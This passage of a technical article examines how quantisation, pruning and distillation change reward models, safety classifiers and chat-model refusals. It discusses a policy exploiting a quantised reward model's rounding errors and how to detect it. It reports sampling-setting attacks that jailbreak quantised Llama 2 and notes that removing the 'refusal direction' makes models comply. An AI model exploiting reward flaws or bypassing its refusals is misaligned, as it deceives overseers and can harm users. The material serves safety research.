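| −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 |

NVFP4 keeps the smallest weight because its grid is finer near zero, but it moves −0.3 by more than INT4 does.

A developer can quantise the weights alone or also the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes for each text. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. This format saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Quantising the activations too, as in W8A8, lets the chip multiply in low precision, but it is riskier because activations change with every text and some are far larger than the rest.

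The number of bits in the weights can be a poor guide to how much quantisation changes a model's output. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantised the chat model Yi-34B in several ways and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A method with 8-bit weights and activations changed 36.4% of the answers that had been correct, while a method with 4-bit weights and unquantised activations changed 5.8%. On Llama 2 70B, the 8-bit method changed 3.1% and the 4-bit method changed 3.7%. In Laya, a standard 8-bit conversion of weights and activations changed 30% of decisions, nearly all because of one kind of layer. When Khan and Tiwari left those layers at full precision, the figure fell to 2.9%.

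Weight-only formats may also save no time on a reward model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) timed two decision models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). Like a scalar reward model, each reads its input once and writes no text. In the serving program vLLM, which used the chip's low-precision arithmetic, FP8 was 1.5 times as fast as 16 bits and NVFP4 was more than twice as fast. In llama.cpp, another serving program, the quantised models were 6–10% slower than at 16 bits. Blagojevich and Sunderland think this is because arithmetic limits the speed of a single pass over a text, whereas chat generation is limited by how fast the chip can load weights.

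Even the speed gain from low precision depended on the load. With 16 concurrent requests, FP8 was slower than 16-bit precision for both models, and the 27B model took 2.3 times as long. Blagojevich and Sunderland did not find the cause. A developer who wants faster scoring should time the reward model at the batch sizes used in training.

### Better rounding: GPTQ, AWQ and quantisation-aware training

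The simplest post-training method rounds each weight to the nearest grid point. GPTQ and AWQ improve on this by first running sample texts, called calibration data, through the network.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Suppose the weights 0.12 and 0.04 always receive equal inputs, so that only their sum, 0.16, matters. Rounding each separately to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.1 and 0, so the sum is 0.06 too low. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.1, adds the missing 0.02 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.06 to 0.1. The sum is then 0.2, which is 0.04 too high.

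AWQ uses the calibration data to find the channels with the largest activations, then scales up their weights before rounding (tianpan.co, *The Quantization Quality Cliff*, 2026). If the weight 0.12 receives large inputs, AWQ might multiply it by 4 and divide the inputs by 4. The scaled weight of 0.48 rounds to 0.5, equivalent to an unscaled weight of 0.125. This reduces the rounding error from 0.02 to 0.005.

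Quantisation methods such as GPTQ and AWQ preserve average performance well. For the Llama 3.1 chat models, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) reports that 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original benchmark accuracy on average, and versions with 4-bit weights kept 99.36%. But GPTQ and AWQ try to keep each layer's output close to the original, and neither measures the effect on the final score. It would make sense to calibrate a reward model on prompts with answers from the policy it will score.

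Quantisation-aware training takes the final score into account. The network computes with rounded weights during training, while the optimiser updates a full-precision copy. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, the optimiser treats its slope as one. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach expensive and impractical because it requires access to the training pipeline. That objection is weaker for a developer who trains a reward model in-house and could simulate the rounding in the last part of Bradley–Terry training.

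### From rounded weights to reversed pairs

Each layer passes its errors on to the next, and thousands of them combine in the final score. A simple model of the result is

r̃ = a·r + noise

where r is the original score, r̃ the quantised one, a the shrinkage factor and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Rounding is deterministic, so "noise" here means an error that varies from answer to answer in no obvious pattern. A constant added to all scores would cancel in every comparison, so the formula leaves it out.

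Shrinkage alone doesn't change how the reward model ranks answers. If quantisation multiplies every score by a = 0.95, a margin of 2 becomes 1.9, and best-of-n picks the same answer. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, shrinking the reward by 5% has the same effect as making the penalty about 5% stronger. The developer can undo this by lowering the penalty by 5%.

Noise can reverse a pair. If two answers have independent errors, the error in their margin has a standard deviation of σ√2. A pair with an original margin Δ flips with probability

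Φ(−aΔ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a = 0.95, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the value in brackets is −0.19/0.141, or −1.34, and the probability is 9%.

| Original margin | Chance of a flip, σ = 0.1 | Chance of a flip, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 4.7% |
| 1 | about 1 in 100 billion | 0.04% |

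If quantisation adds an error with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each score, pairs with a margin above about 0.25 flip less than 5% of the time. The errors in a pair may be correlated, since both answers follow the same prompt. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard deviation of the margin's error from 0.141 to 0.1, and the chance of a flip at a margin of 0.2 from 9% to 3%.

The share of all pairs that flip depends on how many are nearly tied. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small amounts of noise in a language model's choice of token. Applied to answer pairs, with a close to 1, it is

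share of pairs that flip ≈ D × σ/√π

where D is the density of margins near zero. If 5% of pairs have a margin below 0.1, D is 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.1 flips about 2.8% of all pairs. Twice the noise flips about twice as many. Two reward models with equal rounding noise can therefore have very different flip rates if one of them spreads its scores more widely.

### Does the error look like shrinkage and noise?

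The bell-curve assumption fits well in one case, though the models involved are quite different from reward models. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studies two language models that fill in many tokens at once, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. A bell curve with a single fitted width matched the observed flip rates to within 0.1 percentage points on average for one model and 0.8 for the other. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same margin model to whether a chat model refuses a request.

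Studies agree less about shrinkage. *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) found that margins shrink roughly in proportion to their size. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. *HiFA4* (2026) also reports narrower margins when a language model computes its attention step in 4 bits, even on questions that the original and the quantised models all answer correctly.

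In Khan and Tiwari's tests on Laya, quantisation moved margins by a constant amount instead of shrinking them in proportion. A scalar reward model cannot behave in quite this way because its margins add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A beats C by 2, so taking 0.1 off each of the first two margins would take 0.2 off the third. Quantisation may also reduce confidence disproportionately on examples where the original model was already unsure. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work that found this with 4-bit GPTQ.

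Developers can measure a and σ for their own reward model by scoring a few hundred answers with the original and the quantised version, then plotting the quantised scores against the original ones. The slope of the best-fitting line is a, and the scatter around it is σ. The model of shrinkage and noise will probably fail at very low precision. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gradual loss of signal at 4 bits from a breakdown of the network's computation at 2 bits, which better rounding alone cannot repair.

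### Ties in 16-bit scores

Even an unquantised reward model can lose small differences between scores if it outputs them in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models. BF16 has 128 evenly spaced steps between each power of two and the next, so the steps are 0.0078 wide between 1 and 2 but 0.0625 wide between 8 and 16.

Scores of 10.00 and 10.03 both round to 10, so the 0.03 difference disappears and the two answers tie. A score of 10.04 rounds up to 10.0625, because it lies just past the midpoint between the representable values 10 and 10.0625. The difference between 10.03 and 10.04 therefore grows from 0.01 to 0.0625.

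Quantisation's effect on reward scores matters more when the training method normalises rewards within a group. In GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

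| Original score | Advantage | BF16 score | Advantage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | −1.26 | 10 | −0.58 |
| 10.01 | −0.63 | 10 | −0.58 |
| 10.03 | +0.63 | 10 | −0.58 |
| 10.04 | +1.26 | 10.0625 | +1.73 |

The third answer scored above average before rounding, so training would have made it more likely, but rounding puts it below average and training now makes it less likely. If the fourth answer had scored 10.03 or less, all four would have tied after rounding and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

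Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group with a spread of 0.02 as much influence as a group with a spread of 2. This step cancels shrinkage, which reduces the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, but it does not cancel noise. With a = 0.95 and σ = 0.1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in a group whose original scores have a standard deviation of 1. It accounts for more than half if that standard deviation is 0.1, and the policy then learns mostly from rounding errors. Low reward variance therefore makes a quantised reward model less reliable, in addition to slowing learning.

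Developers can avoid most of the ties by computing the scalar head in 32 bits and keeping the score in that format. The head has only a few thousand weights, so this adds almost no compute or memory. Because only margins matter, they can also subtract a constant inside the head so that typical scores lie near zero, where BF16 values are more closely spaced. Neither change removes the errors that earlier layers introduced into the hidden state.

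### Flips behind unchanged accuracy

Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that compression changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven tests and six quantisation schemes, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Harder tests had more flips. A 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge.

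Quantisation can correct as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the first choice is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for incorrect ones. The 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones, and some of those incorrect answers became correct.

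Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right should balance even more closely in a test of pairwise accuracy, because reversing a wrong ranking always makes it right. Quantisation mostly reverses pairs with small margins, and on these the original reward model is right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy on a benchmark like RewardBench could therefore barely change even if many rankings flipped. Rababah and colleagues show that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of items both get right can range from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 90% accuracy, up to 20% of pairs could flip without changing the accuracy.

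In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) examined 50 quantised models on 13 datasets and found that as many as 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Models at 4 bits flipped four to six times as many responses as models at 8 bits.

For reward models, the number of flips is an incomplete measure of harm, since many flips only swap answers with nearly equal scores. Some of these swaps may still matter, because the original reward model may have scored two answers similarly even though one contains an error that people would consider serious. A developer could check the flipped pairs by hand, or with a stronger judge, to find out whether harmless or serious flips are more common.

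### How many flips come from quantisation?

Researchers comparing a 16-bit model with its quantised version often change other things too, such as the serving program or the number of requests processed together. Either of these can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally a decision. In November 2026 Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects separately for the two Clef models on 2,400 decisions, 200 from each of 12 public tests. Each quantisation result in the table compares a quantised model with a 16-bit one in the same serving program.

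| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B | Decisions changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the server, same settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving program, both at 16 bits | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Software routine for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit weights (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| FP8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
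| NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

Quantising to 4 bits always had a clearly larger effect than any other source of change. The 8-bit format with the smallest effect changed only slightly more decisions than the restart with the largest, so a developer who compared that format just once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit Q4_K_M version of the 27B model gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but it changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another. NVFP4 measurably reduced accuracy, by 0.65 points, making 762 decisions worse and 560 better.

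Most flips occurred where the original 9B model was unsure. It had given its preferred option a probability below 0.7 in 16.3% of the questions, and these questions contained all the flips from Q8_0 and 86% of those from NVFP4. But NVFP4 also flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the 9B model had been at least 90% confident.

Restarting a quantised server changed which near-ties flipped but hardly affected how many. Three separately started copies of the 27B model in NVFP4 differed from the original on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, and from each other on up to 22. A training run that spreads its scoring over several servers might therefore rank the same pair of answers differently depending on which server scores it.

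The Clef models resemble reward models more closely than chat models do, because a small head scores each option from the network's hidden states. Blagojevich and Sunderland kept this head at 16 bits in every quantised version. But the Clef models choose among fixed options and learned from different data, so the percentages may not carry over to scores for free-form answers. Both models also belong to the same family, and all measurements come from one type of machine.

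In the same experiment, a larger quantised reward model was more accurate than a smaller one at 16 bits, but slower. The 27B model in Q4_K_M takes up 16.6 GB, slightly less than the 9B model at 16 bits, and was about 1.5 points more accurate, but it took more than three times as long per decision in the same serving program. In NVFP4, the 27B model took only about 1.4 times as long as the 9B model at 16 bits, but its lead fell to 0.8 points.

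### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Quantisation changed more decisions on long inputs. For the 9B model, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the share of changed decisions was higher in the longest quarter of inputs than in the shortest, by 0.35 points for FP8, 1.15 for Q4_K_M and 1.20 for NVFP4. But length is probably not the main cause of the changes. In the test with the longest prompts, which average about 3,100 tokens, the models identify the intent behind a customer's message, and their accuracy hardly changed in any format. All four quantised versions changed more decisions on private business data than on the public tests, but low confidence explained this better than length did.

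Policies trained to reason can write answers of 16,000 tokens or more, far longer than those in this experiment. A developer who scores such answers should measure flips at that length.

In Khan and Tiwari's experiment, quantisation changed far more of Laya's decisions when the inputs were unfamiliar. On questions like those in Laya's training data, moving from 32 to 16 bits changed 0.2% of decisions, and 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 changed 4.3%. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, in a format Laya had never seen, the figures were 2.2% and 21.4%. Laya's accuracy on these questions was close to chance, so most of its choices were nearly tied before rounding.

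Rounding could reverse more of a reward model's rankings as reinforcement learning proceeds. Training moves the policy away from the answers that the reward model learned from, which may narrow the gaps between the reward model's scores and make rounding more likely to change their order. A test on the starting policy's answers could therefore understate the number of reversals later in training.

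### Quantising the policy is a different experiment

Several studies of low-precision reinforcement learning quantise the policy but not the source of the rewards. Rounding then changes which answers the policy generates, but a good answer still receives a high reward. If the reward model is quantised instead, the same answers may receive the wrong rewards.

*QaRL* (2026) covers systems that write answers with a quantised copy of the policy to save time and then update a full-precision copy. The copies assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which can make training unstable. Errors also build up over long answers until the quantised policy produces repetitive or garbled text. The proposed method simulates the quantised policy during the update and limits the size of each change. This method matched 16-bit training results in mathematics, logic and code.

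*QeRL* (2025) found that rounding noise in the policy helped reinforcement learning. The quantised policy tried more varied answers, and its rewards rose faster than those of an unquantised policy trained with the same kind of low-rank tuning. Fixed rules set the rewards, so the noise could not affect the scoring. By contrast, *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that simulating rounding during reinforcement learning impaired learning, and that quantising the policy after training gave better results in mathematics.

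None of these results shows whether a quantised reward model is safe to train against. A direct test would train two identical policies, one against a 16-bit reward model and the other against a quantised copy of it, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest case is the mostly 4-bit judge GPT-OSS-120B, which had no 16-bit counterpart.

### Could a policy exploit a rounding error?

A quantised model that scores the same text twice under the same conditions makes the same rounding error both times. In llama.cpp, the 16-bit Clef models gave identical results on all 2,400 decisions after a restart. Averaging repeated scores would therefore not remove the error, as it would reduce random noise. If the error favours some kind of answer, training will repeatedly reinforce that kind of answer.

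There is some evidence that certain texts consistently produce larger errors. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods tended to make large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. The size of certain intermediate values in the original model helped predict which texts. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ may therefore leave the same answers badly scored. But a policy can exploit an error only if it raises the score, which can't be determined from the error's size alone.

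A simplified case suggests that quantisation would have little effect on the policy early in training. Suppose quantisation acts like a fixed change δ to the weights w of the scalar head, where δ is a tenth as long as w and at right angles to it. The policy then improves its score fastest by moving its hidden states along w + δ. Measured by the original head, each step in this direction gains 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 99.5%, of what an equal step along w would gain.

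The risk grows once answers cannot improve any further along w, because the policy can then raise the quantised score only by moving along δ, which the original head does not reward. The slope along δ is only a tenth as steep, so even a moderate KL penalty may limit this movement. In a real network, δ also varies with the text, and a few unusual texts might have much larger errors. It is therefore important to know whether these errors have a heavy tail, but nobody seems to have measured this for a quantised reward model.

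The original reward model's mistakes are probably easier to exploit than the rounding errors that quantisation adds. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, for example, simple edits fooled unquantised reward models by exploiting errors unrelated to rounding. A policy optimised strongly against either version of the model would probably find such flaws first.

Exploitation of rounding errors is easier to detect than most reward hacking because developers still have the original model. At each checkpoint, they can score a few hundred of the policy's answers with both versions and record the average of r̃ − r. Before training, this average reflects only the fixed difference between the versions. If it then rises, the policy is moving towards answers that the quantised version overrates. With σ = 0.1, the average over 400 answers has a standard error of 0.005, so a rise of 0.02 would be easy to detect.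 Shrinkage lowers r̃ − r as positive scores rise, so developers should first correct for a. The check cannot detect flaws that both versions share.

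## Pruning, distillation and safety judgments after compression

Rounding keeps every weight of a reward model near its old value, but pruning deletes weights and distillation trains a different network. Either can therefore change scores in ways other than shrinking them or adding noise. If the damage is mainly to safety judgments, a developer who checks only average accuracy will miss it. Most of the evidence comes from safety classifiers and chat models, with a few results from distilled reward models.

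### A safety classifier in 0.4 GB

Meta's Llama Guard models read a user's message, with or without the chatbot's reply, and write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) shrank one of these models from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB so that it could run on a phone. They started from the language model Llama 3.2 1B and compressed it before and during its training as a classifier.

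| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original network at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of 16 layers, and 1,792 of 8,192 neurons in each remaining layer | 2.1 GB |
| Store the linear layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the embeddings in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Keep 20 of about 128,000 output tokens | 0.4 GB |

To choose the layers, the team compared each layer's input with its output. A layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If the input is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.995, and the network loses little without that layer. If the layer adds (0, 10), the similarity is only 0.71. The layers to remove are therefore those with the highest similarity. (The paper's wording reverses this rule, although its reasoning about small updates implies it.)

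The team averaged the square of each neuron's activation and removed the neurons with the lowest averages. Averages like these can undervalue parts of a network that matter only on rare inputs. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on all others has a mean square of 0.1, while a neuron with a constant activation of 0.5 has a mean square of 0.25, so pruning removes the first and keeps the second. If the first neuron responds to a rare kind of dangerous request, its removal will hardly affect the results of a test on ordinary texts.

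The linear layers went through quantisation-aware training, with 8-bit inputs and one scale factor per 256 weights. Simple rounding of the embeddings left accuracy almost unchanged. Trimming the output layer did no harm, because the classifier outputs only "safe", "unsafe", category numbers and a few formatting marks. A scalar reward model would gain nothing from this trimming, since its scalar head has already replaced the output layer.

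Distillation then recovered some of the lost quality. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a classifier on labels such as "unsafe", while distillation trains it to match a teacher model's probabilities, say 70% "unsafe" and 30% "safe", which also reflect how clear the case is. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The table gives F1 followed by the false-positive rate, both measured on Meta's internal test set.

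| Language | 8B | 1B | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.851 / 0.060 | 0.847 / 0.135 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.840 / 0.084 | 0.855 / 0.084 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.798 / 0.108 | 0.844 / 0.112 |
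| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.815 / 0.088 | 0.782 / 0.104 |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.819 / 0.099 | 0.825 / 0.130 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 |

In English, the compressed model is a seventh of the size of the uncompressed 1B model and scores half a point higher. That lead is smaller than the gain from distillation, so the other steps probably reduced accuracy somewhat. The compressed model still wrongly flags twice as many harmless English texts as the 8B model.

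Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed model matched or beat the 1B model's F1 in five of the eight other languages. Their figures show this in four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese), and in German only if a deficit of 0.004 counts as a tie. The compressed model's false-positive rate was higher than the 1B model's in six of the eight languages and the same in the other two. In French, it was 7.2%, compared with 1.2% for the 1B model.

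The German results show how a summary score can hide such a change. F1 hardly moved while the false-positive rate more than doubled, which means the compressed model also caught more of the harmful texts. It had become more likely to flag any text, harmful or not. If a developer used it to penalise unsafe answers in reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to refuse harmless German requests.

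The paper warns that adversarial attacks might bypass the classifier but reports no test of this. Its results cover accuracy on ordinary texts, so they don't show whether compression made the classifier easier to fool.

### What a distilled reward model inherits

A distilled reward model's error has two parts:

student − gold = (student − teacher) + (teacher − gold)

A distilled reward model's error combines its deviation from the teacher's scores with the teacher's own error. Distillation reduces the deviation, but only on answers like those in the training data, and the student inherits the teacher's error in full. If the teacher overrates padded answers by 0.5 and the student copies its scores to within 0.1, the student overrates them by 0.4 to 0.6. Developers can measure the deviation without human labels by scoring new answers with both models, but they need a more accurate standard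 than the teacher to measure the teacher's error.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, measured what gets lost in distillation. They collected answers to 10,000 instructions from four chat models and had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each pair. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model on these choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The last column shows results for a student trained with their improved method.

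| Test | GPT-4o as judge | Plain student | Improved student |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, easy chat | 96.1 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 70.7 | 37.7 | 51.1 |
| RewardBench, safety | 87.8 | 69.3 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 75.1 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.8 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 48.2 | 13.6 | 32.2 |

The plain student lost 18.5 points on safety and only 2.8 on easy chat, so in this case distillation harmed safety judgments more than ordinary ones. The losses were larger still where style and substance disagree. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer looks more attractive, the teacher, GPT-4o, did no better than chance. The plain student had learned to prefer style and chose the worse answer about six times out of seven. On the easy part, where the better answer also looks better, the student beat its teacher.

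The training pairs are probably the cause, because when the better of two answers usually looks better too, a small network can fit the labels by looking at style. Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on the original, carefully labelled pairs from the dataset that supplied the instructions. Its scores were 43.2 on the hard part of RM-Bench and 86.5 on safety, but its easy chat score fell to 77.4 and its reasoning score to 60.0.

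Their improved method changes the pairs as well as the loss. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer with as few edits as possible until it is good. For a question about the last element of a Python list, it changes only `L[0]` to `L[-1]`, so style can no longer explain the preference. The teacher also gives both answers scores, and the student learns the gap between them by minimising

((r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l))²

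where r stands for the student's scores and s for the teacher's. If the teacher gives 8 and 5 and the student 2.0 and 0.5, the gaps are 3 and 1.5 and the loss is 2.25. This preserves margins, which the Bradley–Terry loss on bare choices does not. Finally, the student keeps practising text prediction on the teacher's answers, so that it does not lose its general command of language. All three changes raised average accuracy. They mattered most when data was scarce: with 1,000 instructions, the plain student averaged 50.3 on RewardBench, no better than guessing, and the improved one 76.1.

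Policies trained with the improved student also did better. With GRPO, one reached a length-adjusted win rate of 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, compared with 17.9% with the plain student. But GPT-4o was both the judge in these comparisons and the teacher for the reward models, so the result cannot reveal any mistake that a student inherited from GPT-4o.

### Keeping the student close to the teacher during training

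A student learns from one set of answers, but reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards different answers. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), which trains models that generate videos of robots, describes one remedy. Its teacher is a judge that takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video, while the distilled student takes about 20 milliseconds. Each time the policy has had a set number of updates, the teacher scores a batch of new videos and the student trains on those scores. This is like collecting new human labels in each round, but the labels come from the teacher, so it controls only the first part of the error.

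Distillation can also remove written reasoning. In *Z-Reward* (2026), the teacher reasons in words before scoring an answer, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution of scores in a single pass. Such a student is fast, but it estimates the result of a check that the teacher carried out. It seems most likely to fail on unfamiliar answers whose flaws only become apparent when checked step by step.

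When the student writes out its reasoning, the teacher can correct that text, so the student gets feedback on mistakes it actually makes. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a student judge write a critique, then compared the probabilities that the student and teacher gave each word. If the student gave a word 40% and the teacher 10%, the training signal is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, and the word becomes less likely. The experiment aimed to merge specialist teachers into a student of the same size, so the method's value for shrinking a judge is still unknown.

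Su and colleagues also report that when they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics and then on code, its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 71.9% to 68.0%. It rose to 82.2% only after training on safety data. A developer who repairs a pruned reward model by training it on whatever data is available could therefore restore its average accuracy but further weaken its safety judgments.

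### Stable quality, missing refusals

The clearest failure occurs in chat models that developers compress without retraining. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Six were baselines, 34 used llama.cpp formats with roughly 2 to 8 bits per weight, and 11 were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

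Each version answered the same quality and safety tests. Kadadekar defines hidden danger as a case where quality improves or falls by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate on harmful requests falls by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference text.

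| Model | Method | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The smallest models lost the most. Two further versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, made with AWQ and GPTQ, lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught the problem. No 8-bit version showed hidden danger, but there were only four. Their refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points, based on the judge model's labels of the answers.

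The use of 4-bit weights cannot by itself explain the collapse. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format, changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points on the judge's labels, while AWQ changed one by 56.8 points. The formats differ in how they choose scale factors and in the software that runs them. An eight-point gain in quality is also strange after a loss of precision, and may mean that something besides rounding changed the answers.

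The refusal measurements also have weaknesses. Keyword matching and the judge disagreed by up to 65 points on the refusal rate of a single version. One of the nine cases, a 3-bit Llama 3.2 1B, lost 13.6 points on the main measure, but by the judge's labels no model in that format changed by more than 8.2 points. The large losses are harder to dismiss. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and every hidden-danger case still held under its labels.

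Kadadekar also checked whether any quality measure could replace a safety test. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. A rule fitted to one model could therefore lead someone to approve unsafe versions of another.

### Why other studies find less harm

Larger chat models tested in English tend to lose little safety when quantised. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) applied five quantisation methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the 15 combinations produced only nonsense. In the other 14, the success rate of harmful English requests from the HEx-PHI test rose by at most 2.7 percentage points, and it fell in five.

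Other languages fared worse. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests before and after 4-bit GPTQ.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |

Some of the loss may be garbled replies, which the study counts as neither safe nor unsafe. With FP8 and another 8-bit method that sets its scale factors as the model runs, no language lost more than 3.6 points. The compressed Llama Guard showed a similar pattern, performing about as well as before in English but worse in French, Hindi and Indonesian. Safety training usually covers English best, so judgments in other languages may already be closer to the borderline before compression.

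Quantising a model to 8 bits can also make it less safe. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 2 7B by changing the settings that control how it samples words. Under one setting, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against the original model, 39.1% against an 8-bit AWQ version and 42.4% against a 4-bit one. Ordinary helpfulness scores fell by only a few per cent. A test with default sampling settings might have missed the problem.

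Fine-tuning during quantisation did not stop Llama 2 from answering more harmful requests when the training data were unrelated to safety. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that fine-tune a model while quantising it, using a handful of harmless conversations as data. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.3% to 16.9% with one method and 42.3% with the other. When the data were ten harmful examples instead, the share rose above 70% with both methods.

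### The refusal direction after pruning and quantisation

Researchers have looked inside compressed chat models for the cause of such losses. A model's average hidden state for harmful instructions differs from its average for harmless ones, and this difference is called the refusal direction. Removing it from the hidden states makes the model comply with harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

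Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the refusal direction before and after compression in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Quantisation left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Pruning half the weights rotated it, in some cases substantially.

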